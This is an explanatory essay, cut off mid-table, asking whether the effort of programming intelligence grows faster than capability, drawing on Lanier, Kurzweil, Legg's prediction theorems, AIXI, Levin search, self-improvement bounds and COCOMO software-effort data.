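# Does the difficulty of programming intelligence grow faster than the intelligence it buys?

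## What the hypothesis says and how it could be measured

The hypothesis of rising programming difficulty holds that each further step in what an intelligent program can do takes disproportionately more work than the step before, perhaps exponentially more, so that progress in software slows and may eventually stop. It has mainly been used as an objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces that idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could start a chain of ever more capable successors. The chain would slow or stop if the work needed to build each successor grew faster than the machines' ability to do it.

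People who find this hypothesis plausible tend to treat three claims as one, although none implies the next. The rising-effort claim is that programming effort (the human or machine work of designing, writing and maintaining a system) grows faster than capability (what the system can do, on some stated scale). The ceiling claim is that no amount of effort can raise software's capability past a certain level. The brain claim is that the human brain is already close to that ceiling, which would leave machines little room to surpass us.

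Suppose a system of capability level n takes 10ⁿ hours of work to build. Each level takes ten times as much work as the last, but capability has no ceiling, because every level takes a finite number of hours. Level 6 takes a million and level 12 takes a trillion. Ord makes a similar point about the models economists use for research, in which ideas get steadily harder to find. Diminishing returns alone never halt progress in those models, though he adds that this is a by-product of their simple form and that more flexible equations produce a plateau very easily. Rising difficulty does set a practical limit, which is the highest level that current budgets can fund. If budgets grow tenfold every five years, that limit rises by one level every five years for as long as that growth continues.

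Progress can also reach a ceiling without getting harder along the way. A program for noughts and crosses reaches perfect play after an afternoon's work, and the last hour is no harder than the first, but the program's play can't be improved any further. Ord lists several possible sources of a ceiling on intelligence: what even a perfect reasoner could know or predict, how much intelligence a given stock of resources can support, and the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. He also suggests that a system might struggle with its own growing size or complexity. This last possibility falls squarely under the hypothesis about programming, and he notes that it could stop progress before the system is optimal in any sense.

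A ceiling on intelligence might exist but lie a thousand times above the human level. Or the brain might be held back by limits on energy or skull size that do not apply to a data centre. Concluding that the ceiling is near the brain's level therefore takes an extra premise, and an online forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, supplies one. It divides a mind into an "easy" module and a "hard" one and holds that designing the hard one is computationally intractable, so engineers would have to copy it from the brain and could improve only the easy one. The case rests on a resemblance between designing an intelligence and the problems that theorists believe to be intractable, and the post calls its first argument for that resemblance "rather vague". Anyone who accepts the case would also need to explain how evolution solved a problem that engineers cannot.

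### Lanier, Kurzweil and Bowyer

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, gave an influential statement of the worry in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay that the online magazine Edge published in 2000. Lanier thought that programs were getting slower and more bloated as processors got faster, contrary to the belief that software would improve along with Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power for a given cost every year and a half or so. He attributed much of this to what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small change tends to cause a crash rather than a slightly worse result. His later essay *The Gory Antigora* (2006) describes how brittleness leads to lock-in. Once newer programs depend on an older one, the older one becomes much harder to change, and each further addition increases the difficulty.

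Lanier's best-known example is about indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Ten years earlier, this had taken about an hour. His new laptop was faster in every respect, but indexing took all night. Lanier gave several reasons. The work that many algorithms must do grows faster than the data they handle. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, which created a bottleneck. Large programs accumulate old code, and pieces written in different contexts conflict in subtle ways. Programmers in a hurry also leave messy code for their successors.

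The example is weaker than it looks because Lanier did not give the number of files on either machine, so a reader cannot tell whether indexing had started to take more work per file or he just had far more files. Even when work grows faster than the size of a task, the difference can be small. Sorting a list of two million items, for example, takes about 2.1 times as much work as sorting one million.

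Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software, and he claimed only "metaphorical support" for the intrinsic answer. If species are like programs, he reasoned, then evolution has a software crisis too, because it makes large changes only slowly. Germs adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves open the possibility that such achievements could help. He sketched a future in which computers keep improving, software stays mediocre and almost everyone alive works on maintenance. This future involves increasing effort but does not require a fixed limit on what software can do.

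The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Lanier was attacking, replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He denied that complex software has to be brittle, pointing to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He argued that software responds slowly because users keep demanding more functions, and suggested that anyone who doubted this try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also thought programmers' productivity was growing exponentially, though more slowly than hardware. His most important reply was that "self-organizing methods such as neural nets", which engineers used in his own field of pattern recognition, let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Designers do not spell out the behaviour of such systems and often cannot predict it. This is a good answer to Lanier's argument about legacy code, but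 a less complete one to the claim that difficulty grows faster than intelligence, because learning behaviour from data replaces much of the programming work with a need for computing and data, which may also grow.

In a January 2017 blog post, the engineer Adrian Bowyer asked how the resources needed for general intelligence grow with the intelligence. If the relation is linear, a computer ten times bigger or faster is ten times smarter. If it is exponential, he wrote, being ten times smarter takes a machine about 22,000 times bigger or faster. He guessed that the relation is exponential and concluded that the danger from superintelligent machines would be negligible, because they could not get the resources to build smarter versions of themselves. His evidence was thin. He noted that the data available for training neural networks had grown exponentially while the machines had become "a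 little bit smarter", and that evolution had taken three billion years to produce human intelligence. When a reader suggested that some better way of using neurons might overtake the evolved one, Bowyer agreed that the resources needed for networks like ours would then be irrelevant. This is a large concession, because it limits his claim to one method of producing intelligence.

### What "complexity" means

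Bowyer measures difficulty by the size or speed of the machine, and Lanier also counts the labour of programmers. Both use the word "complexity", which has at least three meanings in this debate, and evidence about one meaning is often poor evidence about the others.

Program length is the size of a program in bits or lines of code. Kurzweil used this measure when he observed that the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet gives rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies how the brain grows, and chance and experience determine the rest. So a capable system can have a short description, though that description may still be hard to find.

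Theorists have proved a great deal about running time, the number of steps a computer needs as a problem gets larger, and people have used their results to argue that machines cannot become much more intelligent than we are. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes this argument, including a version by the writer Ramez Naam in which the difficulty of designing minds rises with the square or cube of their intelligence, or exponentially. Branwen mainly objects that the theorems mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases and ignore how fast a given machine runs. A program that needs only good answers to ordinary cases can often get them. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard intractable problem, yet people have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and for 1,904,711 cities they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest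 possible length.

The hypothesis is about design effort, the work of arriving at the program. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed in a short note, *On Understanding Programs*, that this effort is hard to measure because it depends on how the programmer reasons. His example is a program with N successive branches, each of the form "if this condition holds, do one thing, otherwise do another". A programmer can work out what each branch achieves, which takes two steps per branch, and then combine the results in N more steps, for a total of 3N. Or the programmer can trace every possible path through the program. There are 2ᴺ paths, each with N actions to follow, so the total is N × 2ᴺ. With 20 branches, the totals are 60 steps and about 21 million, for the same program of the same length.

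Dijkstra returned to the subject in his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*. Some people had proposed, as a law of nature, that the effort of designing a program grows with the square of its length. Dijkstra said that nobody had proved this, and that with good use of abstraction the effort need not grow faster than the length. Frederick Brooks was more pessimistic in *No Silver Bullet* (1987), arguing that a bigger program contains more *different* parts, that these parts interact, and that the complexity of the whole therefore rises "much more than linearly". Both can be right, because Brooks was describing how much interaction a large program contains, and Dijkstra how much of it a programmer must hold in mind at once. How well abstraction limits the growth of effort in real projects is an empirical question.

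*Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) uses another definition, measuring a system's complexity by its sensors and the number of situations it must perform in. It finds that contingencies grow exponentially as complexity grows linearly. The paper explicitly excludes the difficulty of design, so this finding differs from the hypothesis, although the two sound alike. Twenty on-off sensors have about a million combined readings, and whether a programmer must deal with each one separately is the same question Dijkstra raised.

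### Linear, power-law and exponential cost

"Faster than capability" can describe very different curves. If effort grows linearly, twice the capability takes twice the effort. If it follows a power law, multiplying capability by a fixed factor multiplies the effort by a fixed factor. For example, if effort grows as the square of capability, each doubling of capability takes four times the effort. If effort grows exponentially, *adding* a fixed amount of capability multiplies the effort by a fixed factor. The table sets the effort for level 1 at one unit and, in the exponential column, multiplies it by Bowyer's factor of e (about 2.718) for each added level.

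| Capability level | Linear | Power law (square) | Exponential (factor e per level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 8,103 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 178 million |

At levels 2 and 3, the exponential curve shows less difficulty than the other steep curve. A few early observations therefore cannot distinguish the two, and someone who has seen difficulty rise over a short range has little reason to call the growth exponential.

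Bowyer's 22,000 also appears in the table, as the factor by which difficulty grows between level 10 and level 20, where capability only doubles. A tenfold increase in capability multiplies difficulty by about 8,100 from level 1 to level 10, and by about 66 million from level 2 to level 20. On an exponential curve, the difficulty of becoming "ten times smarter" therefore depends on the starting level, while adding ten units multiplies difficulty by about 22,000 from any level.

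The philosopher David Thorstad draws the matching distinction between relative and absolute growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Going from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Thorstad also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence to a system. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the design effort applied to the system by its recalcitrance. The claim of rising difficulty is then that recalcitrance increases with intelligence, but this leaves the unit of intelligence unspecified.

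### Why the verdict depends on the scale

Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on how their skill is measured. Researchers often report linear improvement, with programs gaining about the same number of Elo rating points each year. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. A steady gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in strength. Both descriptions fit the same game results, and Ord finds it unclear which is better.

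The same switch changes how the required computing grows. On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points. Each further 200 points then takes ten times the computing, so the computing required grows exponentially with Elo. But each tenfold increase in computing multiplies strength by about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so ten times the strength takes a hundred times the computing. This is a power law, shown in the "square" column of the table. If every tenfold increase added 400 points instead, the computing required would grow linearly with strength but still exponentially with Elo.

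This bears on one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling in which computing power grew exponentially and performance only linearly, and he concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For chess and Go, the conclusion depends on using Elo to measure performance. For the other tasks it doesn't, but it still requires a reason to treat equal steps in, say, forecast quality as equal steps in intelligence. Thorstad asks his opponents for the same kind of justification. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he argues that anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware should explain what has become 33 million times greater. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to people who say the gains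 were linear.

The ceiling claim depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth on either one implies unbounded growth on the other. Elo and strength are similar in this sense, so a ceiling on one implies a ceiling on the other, even though linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. The 100% limit on percentage scores is a property of the test. A system that improves from 90% to 99% to 99.9% correct appears to be nearing a limit, yet its average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and can keep rising. Ord gives the converse warning about the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. Even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on that kind of task.

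To test the rising-cost claim, someone has to fix the scale of intelligence before looking at the costs. If an achievement counts as bigger because it was harder to reach, the scale can be made to produce any cost curve. A similar problem arises if intelligence is capability *per unit of input*, which is how Ord describes the view of the AI researcher François Chollet. Plotting cost against intelligence would then put cost on both axes, though this may still be a good definition. Equal steps on the scale also need a meaning outside the test, such as odds of winning or hours of human work. Bowyer's own proposal lacks this. He wanted to plot the number of neurons in different animals against a ranking of the species by smartness, to see whether being ten times as smart takes ten times the brain, but a ranking can't show how many times smarter a crow is than an ant. The scale must also leave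 room for higher scores and keep covering the same range of abilities, or a slowdown may just mean that the test has run out of hard questions.

Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of scale. If one way of building a program takes a hundred times the effort of another to reach the same level, relabelling the levels does not change that ratio. Another way to avoid the problem is to measure algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Efficiency has a natural unit, the doubling, and much recent work on the intelligence explosion uses it for that reason. Ord cautions that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and that even unlimited computing might leave today's kinds of system poor at tasks whose answers nobody can score cleanly.

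## What theorems say about program length and intelligence

Mathematicians can prove theorems about program length, which is an advantage over the other measures of difficulty. If more intelligent programs always had to be much longer, the hypothesis would gain some support, because someone or something would have to produce the extra bits. Some very general abilities do need long programs. But a very short program can have almost any ability if there is no limit on how long it runs, so length alone is a poor guide to intelligence.

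### Shortest programs and the structure in them

The algorithmic complexity of an object, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. A string of a million binary digits that repeats 10 throughout has low complexity, because a one-line program can print "10" half a million times. A string that records a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program has to contain the whole string plus a command to print it, and its complexity is about a million bits. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

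In *Large Limits to Software Estimation*, Lewis (2001) points out that switching to another programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a fixed amount, because a translator between two languages is a program of fixed size. He also recalls that no algorithm can compute this length, called the string's complexity, for every string. Anyone can show that a string is simple by writing a short program that outputs it, but in general nobody can rule out a shorter one.

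The coin tosses are about as complex as a string of that length can be, but they contain nothing worth knowing. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, quotes an account in which a random object is maximally complex "but completely lacking in structure". Sophistication, a term coined by the computer scientist Moshe Koppel, measures only the structured part of a shortest description. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives a precise version. It divides a description into a model, which must be a program that halts on every input, and the data that the model needs to reproduce the object. The object's sophistication is the length of the shortest model among all the divisions whose total length equals the object's algorithmic complexity.

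In Vitányi's example, a record of observations of the planets, the model contains the laws of gravity and the data contain the measurement errors. In the string 101010..., the rule "repeat 10" is the model and the number of repetitions is the data. A string of coin tosses has a sophistication of about zero, because "copy out the data" is a very short model. Vitányi also proved that in some objects nearly all the information is structure.

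The definition allows a short model that runs any other program for some fixed, enormous time and then stops. The laws of gravity can then be counted as data instead of as part of the model, which leaves almost no structure in the model. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) proves something similar for every string that carries little information about the halting sequence, the endless list of which programs eventually stop. For these strings, the curve that Kolmogorov proposed for separating structure from noise is flat, so it doesn't show where the structure ends. These strings probably include every file that a person or computer has ever produced. Epstein concludes that such definitions need restrictions on the allowed models. Without them, sophistication can't measure how much structure a mind contains, because unlimited running time makes long models unnecessary.

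### Legg's theorems on prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked how long a program must be to predict well. He considered programs that read the beginning of an endless binary sequence and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allowed unlimited time, memory and data, so any remaining limit comes from the predictor's length.

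Legg measured a predictor's power by the complexity of the sequences it can handle. A predictor has level n if it can learn every sequence that a program of n bits or fewer can generate. Legg proved that a predictor of level n must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that computes the predictor's next guess and outputs the opposite digit, so the predictor gets every digit of the sequence wrong. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help, because the program can compute which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one.

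A length of n bits is also nearly enough. Legg's construction stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce digits forever. In each round, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced enough digits, then uses one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next digit. Eventually only programs that generate the sequence remain. Storing h takes about n bits, so a predictor of level 1,000 needs roughly 1,021 bits plus a constant.

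On this scale, program length grows linearly with capability. If capability is instead the number of programs whose output the predictor can learn, length grows only logarithmically, because that number roughly doubles with each extra bit. Length does not grow exponentially on either measure. The theorem also applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity. A simple program that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence far more complex than itself, such as a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros.

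In his other main theorem, Legg shows that for any consistent formal system of mathematics that can express statements about a predictor's level, there is a limit above which the system can't prove the level of any particular predictor. Suppose a system could prove that some predictor has level one million. A program could then search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that certifies such a predictor, and print that predictor. The program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. But the predictor has a complexity of about a million bits, so a short program can't print it. The reasoning follows a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Lewis also explains, that a theory with N bits of axioms can't prove any string to be much more complex than N bits. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices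 the limit is "in the order of 1000" bits, or only about 125 bytes.

Powerful predictors still exist. The construction with the stored number h works at every level if h has the right value, and one of finitely many candidates is correct. Beyond the limit, no one can prove which one, so no one can certify the finished program, but an engineer who happened to enter the right value would have a working predictor. Legg writes that mathematics can't be used to discover these algorithms, which is true if discovering one includes proving that it works. He concludes, more modestly, that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, as the development of most complicated things already is.

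Another result in the same paper makes both theorems much less important in practice. Legg showed that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. For the hundredth digit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps. The only sequences that require a long predictor are therefore practically impossible to generate, and nobody is likely to need to predict them. Legg makes the same point and notes that the result also holds for limits that grow even faster than 2ⁿ.

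The short predictor is no use in practice either, because it is too slow. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one that fits. For 50 digits, that takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 160,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps per second. If the predictor has to be fast, Legg's limit applies again. Every fast predictor fails on the sequence made by flipping each digit it predicts, and flipping adds almost no computation, so that sequence is nearly as fast to generate as the predictions.

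### AIXI and Levin search

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent, now called AIXI, with no limit on its running time. It receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. At each step it considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition fits in a few formulas, and Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it.

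He therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length (l) and running time (t) of the programs it considers. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his later and fuller account, describes the procedure. AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps each program proved never to overestimate its expected reward, discarding any longer than l bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for t steps and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that can be proved, in a short enough proof, never to overestimate its reward.

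The program for AIXItl is tiny. It consists of a fixed core plus its limits on program length (l) and computation time per cycle (t), so its length grows with the logarithm of those limits, and doubling l adds about one bit. But each cycle takes about 2ˡ × t steps, and the initial search through proofs usually takes far longer. If some million-bit program could match a human being, then a program only slightly longer than AIXItl's core could too (assuming the proofs exist), but it would need up to 2^1,000,000 times as many steps as the million-bit program. Hutter says that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy problems.

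The same factor appears in a simpler method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each one a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length, and checks their outputs until one is correct. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives an upper bound of 2ˡ × t on the search time, where l is the length of the fastest program for the problem and t is the time to run that program and check its answer. The table shows the bound when t is one second.

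| Length of the program to find | Factor 2ˡ | Longest search time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |
| 800 bits (100 bytes) | 7 × 10²⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²³³ years |

For blind search, the hypothesis is right in its strongest form, because the effort of finding a program grows exponentially with the program's length. If computers doubled in speed every year and a half for a century, Levin search could reach programs about 67 bits longer in the same time. That is roughly eight more characters, while a line of ordinary code is about a hundred.

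*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) replaces the enormous factor with a factor of five. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that one program does the same job as another within a stated time, and it spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. If there is an undiscovered method for multiplying very large matrices quickly, and such a proof exists for it, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies them at least a fifth as fast. But it also needs a fixed amount of time to find the proof, and Hutter calls the bounds on that time "tremendous". If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the bound exceeds 10³⁰² steps.

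These results show that a longer program can need less computing. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game fits on a page, but it would never finish its first move. A longer program with knowledge of good positions plays very well in seconds. Hutter gives the example of a coded message whose key depends on the factors of a large number. AIXI has very little to learn to read the message, because the decoding rule is short, but working out the factors takes an impractically long time. He accepts that practical systems will probably need many special-purpose methods, even though the theory fits in a few lines. So the length of a real AI program may mainly reflect how much running time its designers needed to save.

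The factor of 2ˡ doesn't apply to programmers either, because they don't search blindly. Suppose someone can find an 800-bit program in forty steps of 20 bits each, checking each step before starting the next. The search then takes at most about 42 million trials. At one second per trial, that is about 16 months, compared with about 10²³³ years for a blind search. Dijkstra's programmer saved work in a similar way, by settling what each branch of a program does before combining the branches. Whether the effort of designing intelligence grows exponentially therefore depends on whether improvements come in small pieces that people can test separately, and the theorems about program length don't establish whether they do.

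Hutter raises the contrary possibility that evolution stored valuable and nearly incomputable information in our genes, such as the early digits of Chaitin's number Ω, which could be used to answer many questions that no formal procedure can settle. No one could then derive an efficient mind from a simple definition. He doesn't claim that this happened, and it seems unlikely, because the time needed to work out those digits grows faster than any computable function, and evolution has had only a few billion years. Even if it did, the information would have to fit into the genome, where engineers could look for it. The genome's 3.1 billion base pairs hold at most about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil's much smaller figure leaves out the repetitions.

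### Can a program make something more complex than itself?

Some people have argued from algorithmic complexity that no machine can design a better machine. The blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* describes the idea as one of several "Godel-inspired" challenges to self-improving minds. The argument starts from a correct inequality. If a program p runs without any input, prints a program q and stops, then

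K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where K is algorithmic complexity and c is a small constant. The reason is that p, together with an instruction to run it, is already a complete description of q, so the shortest description of q can't be much longer than p.

The argument also assumes that q must have a higher complexity than p whenever q is more intelligent, which is false. One reply to the forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* was that an interpreter, a program that can run any other program, has a fixed complexity but can run programs of unlimited complexity. Another reply was that a machine may be able to simulate its successor only very slowly, while the successor, once built, runs fast. Levin search is a third counterexample, since it is very short and solves every problem of its type that any program can solve. Something with low algorithmic complexity can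 also be hard to find. A short program that goes through all proofs until it reaches one of Fermat's Last Theorem will print a proof of low complexity, although mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one.

The inequality also holds only if p receives no outside data. If p reads data d, the limit on q's complexity becomes K(p) + K(d) plus a constant. A program that reads a billion bits of text can therefore produce a successor up to a billion bits more complex than itself. The weights of a trained neural network contain information from its training data in this way.

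Randomness also raises the limit. A program that copies a million coin tosses into its successor makes the successor about a million bits more complex than itself, though none of the new complexity is structure. For the successor to be better, something has to select among random variants. If a program makes a million random variants of itself and keeps the one that does best on a test, the choice contributes up to 20 bits of information about the test. A program that asks people questions, runs experiments or competes with other programs can do better than random variation, because it can choose the most informative questions.

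A stronger version of the argument looks only at information about the outside world. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, processing cannot increase the mutual information between two random variables, which is how much one reveals about the other. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* warns that the corresponding claim about individual strings is "not evident at all" and has to be treated separately. The general point still seems right to me in everyday cases. For example, nobody can work out the height of a mountain they have never heard of by thinking harder.

 

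But a closed machine can still become much better at using the information it already has, for instance by finding faster methods.

The mathematician John von Neumann reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the pessimists. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his view that machines that build other machines have "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", so that each machine builds something simpler than itself. Above that size, he thought, machines can build ever more complex successors. He had in mind a machine that builds whatever it reads a description of. Given a description of itself, it makes a copy, and given a description of a larger machine, it makes the larger machine. This doesn't conflict with the inequality, because the description is data that someone or something (such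 as random mutation and selection) has to supply. The passage gives no figure for the critical size, so nobody can use it to tell whether a given program is above that size.

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list message about recursive self-improvement, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) asked for a model in which agents improve themselves with no outside information about how to do it. He excluded genetic algorithms whose fitness test comes from outside. One participant assumed that a machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, quoted in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008), of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given limit, so the complexity of the descendants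 must eventually exceed every limit.

A closed self-improving program gains complexity extremely slowly. Yampolskiy reports the main result of a paper Mahoney later drafted, which is that the complexity of such a program's nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The original program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth version, and writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. A million generations therefore add about 20 bits, and a billion billion add about 60. De Blanc's machine gains complexity at about this rate and never gets any smarter. Conversely, a program could become a thousand times faster without gaining any bits. The bound severely limits what a closed program can come to know, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that read, experiment and talk to people, because they aren't closed.

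Closed self-improvement may also stop simply because the available gains run out. Yampolskiy describes applying a program that makes other programs faster to its own code. To use illustrative figures, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proves a similar limit. It counts a round of self-improvement as a recursive gain if, for example, the new system can achieve a comparable further improvement in fewer steps than its producer needed. If the size of the improvement and the amount of input stay fixed and the first system needs w steps, there can be at most w − 1 such reductions, because each one saves at least one step. A longer run of gains has to involve bigger improvements or different inputs, and the proof sets no limit on those.

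### Alexander's argument and its loophole

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues against an intelligence explosion without using program length. He measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers to ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A program can stand for an ordinal by printing programs that stand for smaller ones. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, one that prints only that program stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for all the whole numbers stands for ω. Alexander thinks ordinals are a reasonable measure because finding programs for larger and larger ones takes pattern recognition and invention. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those it would know a program for if it could think forever.

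If agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B believes only true things, A can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that this new program also stands for an ordinal, one larger than any B can name. By Alexander's measure, A is therefore more intelligent than B. Alexander applies this to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows the code of what it designs and makes sure that it doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods, so the design should always rank below the designer. For readers who reject his measure, he adds that no endless chain of agents can exist in which each one knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because no sequence of ordinals can descend forever.

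The mathematics is sound, but the measure doesn't account for how long a computation takes. Someone who writes a chess program knows its code and could, with unlimited time, work out every move it would make, but that doesn't help in a game played under a time limit. The theorem about chains also sets no practical limit on the number of generations, because a chain that starts at ω can step down to any whole number, such as a trillion, and then take a trillion more steps.

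The assumption about truthfulness is doubtful too. Designers usually come to trust their systems by testing them, but that is weaker than knowing that everything the system believes is true. Learning from experience does not by itself defeat the argument, because Alexander allows the designer to know everything the new machine has observed. But a designer that knows the code and all the observations may still be unable to prove that the machine is never wrong.

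Alexander himself describes a loophole. Two machines could design a third, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't apply, and the third machine could outrank them both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, by which no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. It would be strange if whether an intelligence explosion could happen depended on whether the machines kept their code secret from each other, which suggests that the measure tracks something other than the ability to design better machines.

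### Physical bounds

Physics limits how fast a computer can run and how much it can store. Yampolskiy cites several researchers who have studied these limits, and the best-known figures come from the physicist Seth Lloyd. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd considered a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits it to 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all its mass could be used as energy, E would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The computer could store about 10³¹ bits. In a 2002 paper, Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits (not counting any stored in gravity).

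A leading AI chip today performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Lloyd's bound is about 10³⁵ times higher. No one expects to build his laptop, which would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion, but Yampolskiy agrees that we are far from any limit of this kind. Neurons face separate and much tighter energy limits.

The same figures rule out blind search, even on a computer far more powerful than any we can foresee. A computer made of the entire universe could have performed 10¹²⁰ operations by now, which is about 2³⁹⁹. Even if testing a program took a single operation, that would be enough to try every program only up to about 398 bits, which is less than 50 bytes.

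## Evidence from ordinary software projects

Records of real projects can help show whether people can build large programs in separately testable pieces. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared the size of finished programs with the hours people spent on them, mainly so that they could quote a price before work starts. In most of these comparisons, effort grows roughly in proportion to size, sometimes a little faster or slower, but nowhere near exponentially. But a program's size is a poor measure of what it can do, so these records support only limited conclusions about intelligence.

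### The COCOMO formula

Early formulas for estimating software effort were linear, and they worked badly. In the 1960s, the System Development Corporation collected data on 169 projects for the US Air Force and fitted a formula that added up points for 13 characteristics. For a project that scored zero on all of them, the formula gave an effort of minus 33 person-months. Barry Boehm concluded from this in *Software Engineering Economics* (1984) that software development has too many non-linear aspects for a linear formula to work well.

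Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, proposed a different form in his Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO:

effort = a × sizeᵇ

Effort is measured in person-months and size in thousands of lines of delivered code. The constant a sets the overall level of effort, and the exponent b determines how effort grows with program size. If b is 1, twice the code takes twice the effort. If b is above 1, each line takes more effort in a larger program, which economists call a diseconomy of scale. If b is below 1, each line takes less effort in a larger program, which is an economy of scale. The formula is a power law for any value of b.

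Boehm analysed 63 projects and set an exponent for each of three types. It is 1.05 for small projects in a familiar and forgiving setting, 1.20 for ambitious projects under tight constraints, and 1.12 for those in between. One of his examples of the ambitious type is the communications software for a new electronic funds network. At 10,000 lines, the formula estimates the effort as 2.8 × 10^1.20, or 44 person-months. At 20,000 lines it gives about 102, so doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.3.

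| Exponent b | Effort for 2 times the size | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 11 | 126 | 1,413 |
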